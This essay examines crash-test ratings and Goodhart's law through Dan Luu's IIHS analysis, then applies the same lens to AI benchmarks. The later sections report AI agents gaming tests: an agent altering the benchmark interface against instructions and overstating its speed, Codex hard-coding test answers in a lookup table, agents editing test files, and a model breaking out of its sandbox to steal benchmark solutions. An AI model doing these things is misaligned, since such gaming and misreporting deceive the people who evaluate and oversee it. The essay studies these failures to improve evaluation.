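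lives saved = *D* × *E* × (*g* − *g*₀) / (1 − *E g*)

Dividing by 1 − *E g* scales the actual deaths up to the number there would have been with no Good cars. In an invented example where the share of Good cars rises from 20 to 90 percent, and *E* is 0.47 (the paper's figure for belted people in side crashes), the formula gives 570 lives saved for every 1,000 people who died.

The calculation assumes that without the ratings, the share of Good cars would have stayed at its baseline level for up to 25 years. This is a strong assumption because federal rules, the government's own ratings and ordinary engineering progress would have improved some cars anyway. Schumacher and her colleagues tried to remove part of this effect by comparing only vehicles with airbags and, from certain model years, stability control. They also argue that the estimate may be too low, because IIHS's tests helped spread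 side airbags and may have improved cars IIHS never rated.

People in lower-rated cars wore belts less often, so the analysis treats belted and unbelted deaths separately. But it divides both by the number of registered vehicles, which does not account for how many people wear belts. If people in Good cars wear belts more often, those cars will have fewer unbelted deaths per registered vehicle even if they protect no better. This may be one reason the moderate overlap rating appears 44 percent effective for unbelted people and only 19 percent for belted ones. Unbelted people make up over half of the 48,352.

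All three researchers work for IIHS, so the institute is judging its own programme. Teoh also co-wrote the small overlap study. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, was more cautious in a 2024 report. It credited vehicle safety technology of all kinds with saving 40,348 lives in 2019. But it gave no separate figure for any testing programme, except for the first few years of its own ratings, because it had already counted the improvements under other headings.

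The tests that Luu studied also account for little of the total. The moderate overlap and original side tests account for about 43,000 of the lives, the driver-side small overlap test for 3,592, and the passenger-side version for 185.

### Death rates by model

Luu looked for Volvo's advantage in IIHS's death rates for individual models and didn't find it. In the report on 2014 models, two Volvos were roughly in the middle of their classes. The previous report included one Volvo, which was among the best in its class, and the next report included one that was among the worst. Between the 2014 and 2017 models, the Volkswagen Golf went from one of the highest death rates of any vehicle to one of the lowest.

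Much of this is due to small samples. IIHS includes a model if it has at least 100,000 registered vehicle years (one vehicle registered for one year) or 20 deaths, according to *Driver death rates by make and model*. A model with 100,000 vehicle years and the recent average death rate for midsize luxury SUVs, 17 per million vehicle years, would have 1.7 expected deaths and an 18 percent chance of none. Luu objects that some of IIHS's confidence intervals start at zero, even though nobody believes that a car carries no risk of death. He would combine each model's result with the average for its class or make, which would pull extreme values towards more plausible ones.

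IIHS's *Procedure for calculating driver death rates by vehicle make and series* (2026) adjusts the rates for drivers' age and sex but not for mileage, so a car that people drive less looks safer. The rates also exclude passenger deaths, so if a manufacturer strengthened only the driver's side or left plain seat belts in the back, they wouldn't show any resulting harm to passengers.

Volvo does better in newer driver death rates than in those Luu read. In IIHS's *Driver death rates remain high for small cars, models with powerful engines* (2026), the four-wheel-drive XC60 and XC90 each have 7 driver deaths per million vehicle years, compared with an average of 37 for all models. Volvo, Mercedes and BMW make seven of the 20 models with the lowest rates and none of the 20 with the highest. Hyundai, Dodge and Nissan, all in Luu's bottom tier, make 12 of the 20 models with the highest rates.

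That pattern agrees with Luu's ranking, but differences in price would produce a similar pattern. IIHS thinks the low death rates of luxury vehicles mostly reflect who drives them and how. The Volkswagen Atlas also has one of the lowest rates, even though Volkswagen is another make in Luu's bottom tier. The two Volvos are still well below their class average of 17, but their rates may be based on only a handful of deaths.

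### Tesla and the 2024 update

In 2024 Luu added an analysis of deaths per mile for 2018 to 2022. The makes with the highest death rates were, in descending order, Tesla, Kia, Buick, Dodge and Hyundai. He had not ranked Buick, and he treated Kia as equivalent to Hyundai. He saw the result as a strong case for moving Tesla to the bottom tier, especially since expensive, heavy cars like Teslas usually have low death rates. He was cautious about the good results of his top three makes because price and weight might explain them.

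His description matches a study that the car-search company iSeeCars published in November 2024, using federal data on fatal crashes. In *Debunking Tesla "Safest Car On The Road" claims*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman reports that Tesla's Model Y had the sixth-highest death rate per mile of the models in the study. Tesla's supporters disputed the arithmetic. Koopman replies that he sees no reason for flaws in the method to favour one make over another, so the ranking is probably right even if the absolute rates are wrong.

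That defence works for an error that affects every make equally. But a rate per mile also depends on an estimate of how far each make's cars travel, and if that estimate were too low for Tesla alone, Tesla would move up the ranking. No Tesla appears among IIHS's 20 highest driver death rates for 2023 models, though that list covers different years and measures driver deaths per registered vehicle.

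Even if the ranking is right, Teslas may still protect people as well as their crash-test scores suggest. Crash tests measure how well a car protects people in a crash, while deaths per mile also depend on how often and how fast people crash. Koopman points to reckless or distracted driving and to drivers who rely too much on automation.

### Two strengths of Goodhart's law

In the usual, fairly weak form of Goodhart's law, a measure becomes a less reliable guide to the goal once it becomes a target. A stronger version, from machine learning, is that pursuing the measure effectively enough makes results on the goal itself worse. For example, when a model trains for too long on a fixed set of examples, its results on new data often improve at first, then level off and decline, while its score on the training examples keeps rising.

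The car case fits the weak version. By 2021, the Mazda CX-5 and the Honda HR-V both had Good ratings in the old side test, but the HR-V did worse in the harder side test, where its door post began to tear away. A Good rating in the old frontal test did not reflect how well a car protected people in the back seat.

The strong version is true only if manufacturers took away more protection in unscored crashes than they added in scored ones. This can't happen in the model of a firm's choices, which gives each crash type its own cost, but real firms divide money, weight and engineering time among crash types. Still, there is little sign that they made such a trade. IIHS attributes the gap between front and back seats to better protection in front and says the second row has not become less safe. When manufacturers reinforced the driver's side, they generally left the passenger side as it was.

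The average driver death rate rose from 28 per million vehicle years for 2011 models to 37 for 2023 models, while small overlap scores went from mostly bad to nearly all Good. This could support the strong version, but the death rate also depends on how far and how fast people drive, and Teoh and Monfort found that drivers of better-rated cars were less likely to die if they crashed. Crashes with the largest class of heavy pickups kill 110 drivers of other vehicles per million vehicle years, compared with an average of 53. The ratings probably didn't cause this, because a heavy vehicle has no advantage in IIHS's tests against a fixed barrier.

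Even the weak version needs a qualification. Small overlap scores predicted deaths while they still varied, so they reflected safety even though carmakers were pursuing them. The rating stopped distinguishing between new cars mainly because almost all of them earned the top grade. IIHS retired its roof-strength and original side tests in 2022 and its original moderate overlap test in 2024 (IIHS, 2025).

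## The case in discussions of AI evaluation and specification gaming

Luu's crash-test post is relevant to two concerns in AI research. One is whether a model's benchmark scores carry over to other tasks. The other is specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal objective without achieving what the objective's designer wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking when an AI system games its reward or grader.

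Writers on AI evaluation and specification gaming seem to have made almost no use of the post. The only known link to it from a forum that regularly covers AI safety is in a discussion about choosing a safe car. One participant wondered which manufacturers optimize for the tests, another linked to Luu, and the exchange was only about cars. AI researchers who compare evaluations with car testing use other examples, such as the Volkswagen emissions scandal. The parallels between Luu's crash-test results and particular AI experiments are therefore an interpretation that the experimenters did not offer. Luu has since written at length about AI benchmarks, but he returned to the example of Sun's compiler rather than to cars.

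### An AI agent writes a regex engine

In *The benchmarkpocalypse* (2026), Luu argued that AI has made it trivial to game a large benchmark suite, which used to take skilled engineers a lot of time. To demonstrate this, he had an AI agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write a regex engine, a program that searches text for patterns. The agent ran in a loop for a month. Luu told it not to overfit to the benchmark but otherwise hardly supervised it.

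The goal was to beat the regex library for the programming language Rust on rebar, a public suite of regex benchmarks. After about two weeks the agent's engine roughly matched Rust's, and after two more it appeared to be 1.4 times faster. Luu then ran a held-out test using the benchmarks for ripgrep, a search tool. The agent's engine was about 10 times slower than Rust's on these, not counting searches so slow that he gave up waiting for them.

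Next Luu told the agent that he would judge it on a held-out set. The engine improved, but it was still 2.4 times slower than Rust's on that set overall and 4 times slower on the benchmarks he thought mattered. Mentioning a held-out set seemed to help after the instruction not to overfit had failed. But Luu did not compare the agent with one that worked for the same extra time without being told about the set, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra work. He says he has not tried enough examples to know whether the trick works generally.

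The original figure of 1.4 was also wrong. Before publishing, Luu discovered that the agent had changed the interface between the suite and the engine, against his instructions, which allowed extra optimizations. With the proper interface, the engine was 1.5 times *slower* than Rust's on the public suite. This made mentioning a held-out set seem more effective, because the engine now did only 1.6 times worse on the held-out set than on the public one, instead of the 3.4 times implied by the false figure.

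After a few more hours of work, the agent reported that its engine was 1.28 times faster than Rust's. Luu spent another minute looking for cheating and found several cases. In one test, the engine returned the number of matches without reading the text. In another, it searched many lines at once, although the test was supposed to search line by line. With these fixed, the engine was 1.4 times slower than Rust's. The agent ran overnight and reported that the engine was now 1.5 times faster, and Luu stopped there.

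Luu warns that his numbers are more likely than usual to be wrong. He meant to spend only half an hour on the write-up, and he had found a problem in each of the first two benchmarks he looked at, which suggests there are others. The exact ratios matter less than the fact that both leads he checked disappeared.

### Single-number rankings

Luu is also sceptical of rankings that reduce each AI model to one score. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, he responds to them with "show me the distribution". His example is DeepSWE, a benchmark of about 100 programming tasks that each model attempts four times. On most tasks, each of the best models either passes every time or fails every time, so a few tasks determine the ranking. Replacing one of those tasks can reverse the top two models, and replacing a few can raise a model that looked much worse.

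Chance has a large effect too. In one of Luu's small tests, the standard deviation between runs of a single model was 7.5 percentage points of speedup, while the best and worst averages across several GPT models and settings were only about 7 points apart. One run per model would therefore be very weak evidence of how the models compare, much as one crash test of the Dodge Dart would have missed the door that opened.

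Luu found a purer case of overfitting when he built a program to play the board game Azul. He could easily make changes that let the program beat all its earlier versions and appeared to raise its Elo rating by 1,000 or 2,000 points, but it played no better against humans or programs with a different style.

For carmakers, a good rating brought in customers, as Volvo's dealers found in 2012. Luu doubts that public benchmarks have much influence on which AI model people use. Anthropic's business grew much faster than OpenAI's while GPT-5.5 was beating Anthropic's Opus models on most public benchmarks. If benchmarks have little influence, the sales reward *r* in the model of a firm's choices would be small. Firms can still want a high score for other reasons. Luu mentions startups that make inflated benchmark claims when they are raising money.

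### New questions of an old kind

By mid-2024 the top models scored over 95 percent on GSM8k, a public set of grade-school maths problems that OpenAI had released in 2021. Developers train models on text from the internet, so the training data for some models might have included these problems. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,205 new problems in the same style. People wrote the problems without help from AI, and the researchers kept the set, called GSM1k, private.

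The comparison is valid only if the new problems are no harder than the old ones. When people tried to pick out the one new problem among five, they succeeded 22 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected by chance. People working under time pressure also solved slightly more of the new problems than the old ones.

Accuracy fell by up to 8 percent on the new set. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on it at almost every size, and Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama showed the same pattern less strongly. Gemini, GPT and Claude models dropped little or not at all. The largest Mistral model was the only one in its family with no sign of overfitting. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral cleaned the training data for that model alone, so they think a strong enough model learns to solve such problems even if it has seen some of the answers. Even Phi-2, which dropped 6 percent, solved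 more than half of the new problems.

These results are dated because such problems no longer challenge leading models. They were also much milder than the first small overlap results. The test's design may explain part of the difference. GSM1k used new questions of the same kind, which is more like crashing a second car in the same way than like moving the barrier. It could expose memorized answers, but not a skill that developers had neglected because no benchmark covered it.

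*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) made a broader comparison and also found little sign of gaming. It estimated models' capabilities twice, once from benchmarks on which a leading lab had published a score and once from the rest. The first estimates were only 0.12 capability units higher, a difference the paper calls small. But publishing a score is a rough sign that a lab optimized for the benchmark, and a lab may also train for skills that raise scores on both groups of benchmarks.

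### Hidden tests for coding agents

A closer match to the change IIHS made comes from Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*. They gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. For each task, the agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests, most of which checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests then used the features in combination. The specification required the combinations to work, so a correct program would pass both sets. The measure of reward hacking is the gap between the two pass rates:

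Δ = *s*(visible) − *s*(hidden)

Every model came close to full marks on the visible tests, but results on the hidden ones varied widely. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, scored roughly 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests, depending on the method used to search for better solutions. Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code length, though length explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps, so newer agents may do better than the leading models in the study, GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, which their developers have since replaced.

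The most blatant exploit came from OpenAI's agent Codex, whose task was to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" looked up the answers in that table, and passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones, but the search procedure selected the table because it had a higher visible score. The table was useless outside the test, whereas Sun's compiler trick made some customers' programs faster.

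Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, the features worked separately but not together, as in a database program that passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between visible and hidden test results as reward hacking, though they acknowledge that such failures are not deliberate. The label is doubtful when an agent failed because it could not do the harder task.

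They tested this by adding combinations of features to the visible tests. On one database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent had been able to do better but had no reason to. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it hardly changed. By the same reasoning, the carmakers' quick improvements after a new test suggest neglect rather than inability.

The closest parallel to the carmakers' case is a different C compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. Its developer tested it against a standard suite of more than 900 programs, and it passed them all. On SpecBench it passed 97.8 percent of the visible tests and 83.3 percent of the hidden ones. Almost all the failures were programs containing errors, such as a function call with too many arguments, which the compiler should have rejected. The standard suite had no such programs.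 Nobody had cheated, and the compiler worked well on valid code, but it was weak where it hadn't been tested, as the RAV4 was on its right side.

Even 83.3 percent overstates how well the compiler did on unfamiliar tests, because 150 of the 299 hidden tests came from the suite the developer had used. If the compiler passed all 150, it passed only about two-thirds of the other 149.

Hidden tests are less useful for telling cheating from honest failure. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in a setting where they could easily hard-code the answers or edit the test files. Codex and Claude Code both cheated explicitly. The study looked for cheating with hidden tests, a check for edited test files, and a language model judge, and compared the results with human review. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added very little.

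One likely reason is that an honestly written program with a bug also fails hidden tests, while a program whose author tampered with the test files may still pass them. To find out why something scores well on one test and badly on another, someone has to inspect the program or car itself. Luu found the cheating in his regex engine that way, and IIHS engineers learned why the RAV4 did badly on the right by taking off its bumper cover.

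### How far the analogy goes

The comparison between cars and AI models works best when applied to what developers choose to optimize. A carmaker decides which crashes to design for, and an AI developer decides which tasks to train on and which scores to publish. In both cases, a test the company did not optimize for can reveal what it left out.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) objects to using crash tests as a model for AI regulation. Physics lets engineers extend a crash result to other conditions, so a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should also withstand one at a lower speed. Developers have no comparable theory of which variables determine an AI model's output, so a good benchmark score guarantees little about daily use.

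This is right about speed, but the guarantee is narrow. The small overlap test kept the old speed, and many cars with Good ratings still did badly. Engineers could at least use physics to explain the failure. AI developers often have no such explanation, which makes it harder for them to predict where the next gap will be.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, has written that he wishes AI safety research were like car safety research. He argues that test crashes give a fairly good idea of real ones, and that drivers can find many other faults on quiet roads. If something still goes wrong, it usually leads to a handful of accidents, a recall and a better design. He calls this picture an oversimplification.

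Luu's results suggest that the first part is too generous, since a Good rating in the old frontal test was a poor guide to small overlap crashes. The correction also came only after years of deaths in well-rated cars. Learning this way is bad enough with cars, and it would be unacceptable for an AI system whose first serious failure could be catastrophic.

### Systems that can recognize a test

Unlike a car's steel frame, its software can behave differently when it is being tested. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen cars switched to a cleaner mode during laboratory emissions tests. On the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* uses this case to show how an evaluation can break down. In a milder example that Luu gives from computing, some makers of graphics cards added code to their drivers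 that detected a benchmark and lowered the image quality to raise the score.

People wrote the detection code in both cases, but a language model can learn to recognize a test without anyone intending it. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) borrows the legal term for Volkswagen's software and cites a 2025 study in which Abdelnabi and Salem found traces of test awareness in reasoning models' internal activity, then strengthened or weakened that awareness. This changed how readily the models complied with harmful requests, though the size and direction of the effect differed from model to model.

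A capable model may also attack the test itself. OpenAI was testing a new model on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability, with the model's safeguards against hacking turned off. The model broke out of its isolated environment, hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and tried to steal the solutions. NIST, the US standards agency, says evaluators increasingly need to consider loopholes in their tasks, partly because models may have learned reward hacking during training.

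*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes both AI systems and the organizations that build them as learning what evaluators look for. Luu's method relies on a new crash test catching a manufacturer that has not prepared for it, but a new safety test may not catch a model that behaves well whenever it recognizes that it is being tested, even if it doesn't know which test it is. This is less of a problem for tests of ability, since knowing that a maths problem is a test doesn't help a model solve it, although the model could still do badly on purpose.

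Researchers exposed the Volkswagen problem by measuring emissions on the road, and AI evaluators also need evidence from ordinary use. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) draws this lesson from older safety fields, where evaluation improved safety because it tracked real-world risks. It adds that those fields kept refining their measures and built institutions to run the tests. IIHS has done much of this by changing its tests as they stopped distinguishing between car models and by checking its ratings against driver deaths.

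### How long a new test stays new

A test stops being out of sample once developers can prepare for it, as many carmakers did before the first passenger-side ratings. When Luu looked for held-out benchmarks to test his regex engine, the first few he found were already in the public suite.

Keeping a test private can keep it useful for longer. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private and promised to publish it by June 2025, or sooner if open models got good enough. They still had to send the questions to outside companies to test those companies' models, and trust the companies not to train on them. Zhao and colleagues released SpecBench together with its hidden tests, so future developers could train on those tests or optimize against them.

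A test can also become less useful without anyone training on it. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) points out that researchers learn from published results which methods score well and build on them, so later models reflect some information about the test. The paper also cites several studies of popular datasets and machine-learning competitions that found little overfitting of this kind, so a reused test doesn't always lose its value quickly.

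AI evaluators have an advantage over IIHS because they can keep their questions secret and reuse them on new models until the questions leak. IIHS publishes its test procedures, so any manufacturer can build the same barrier and crash its own cars into it.
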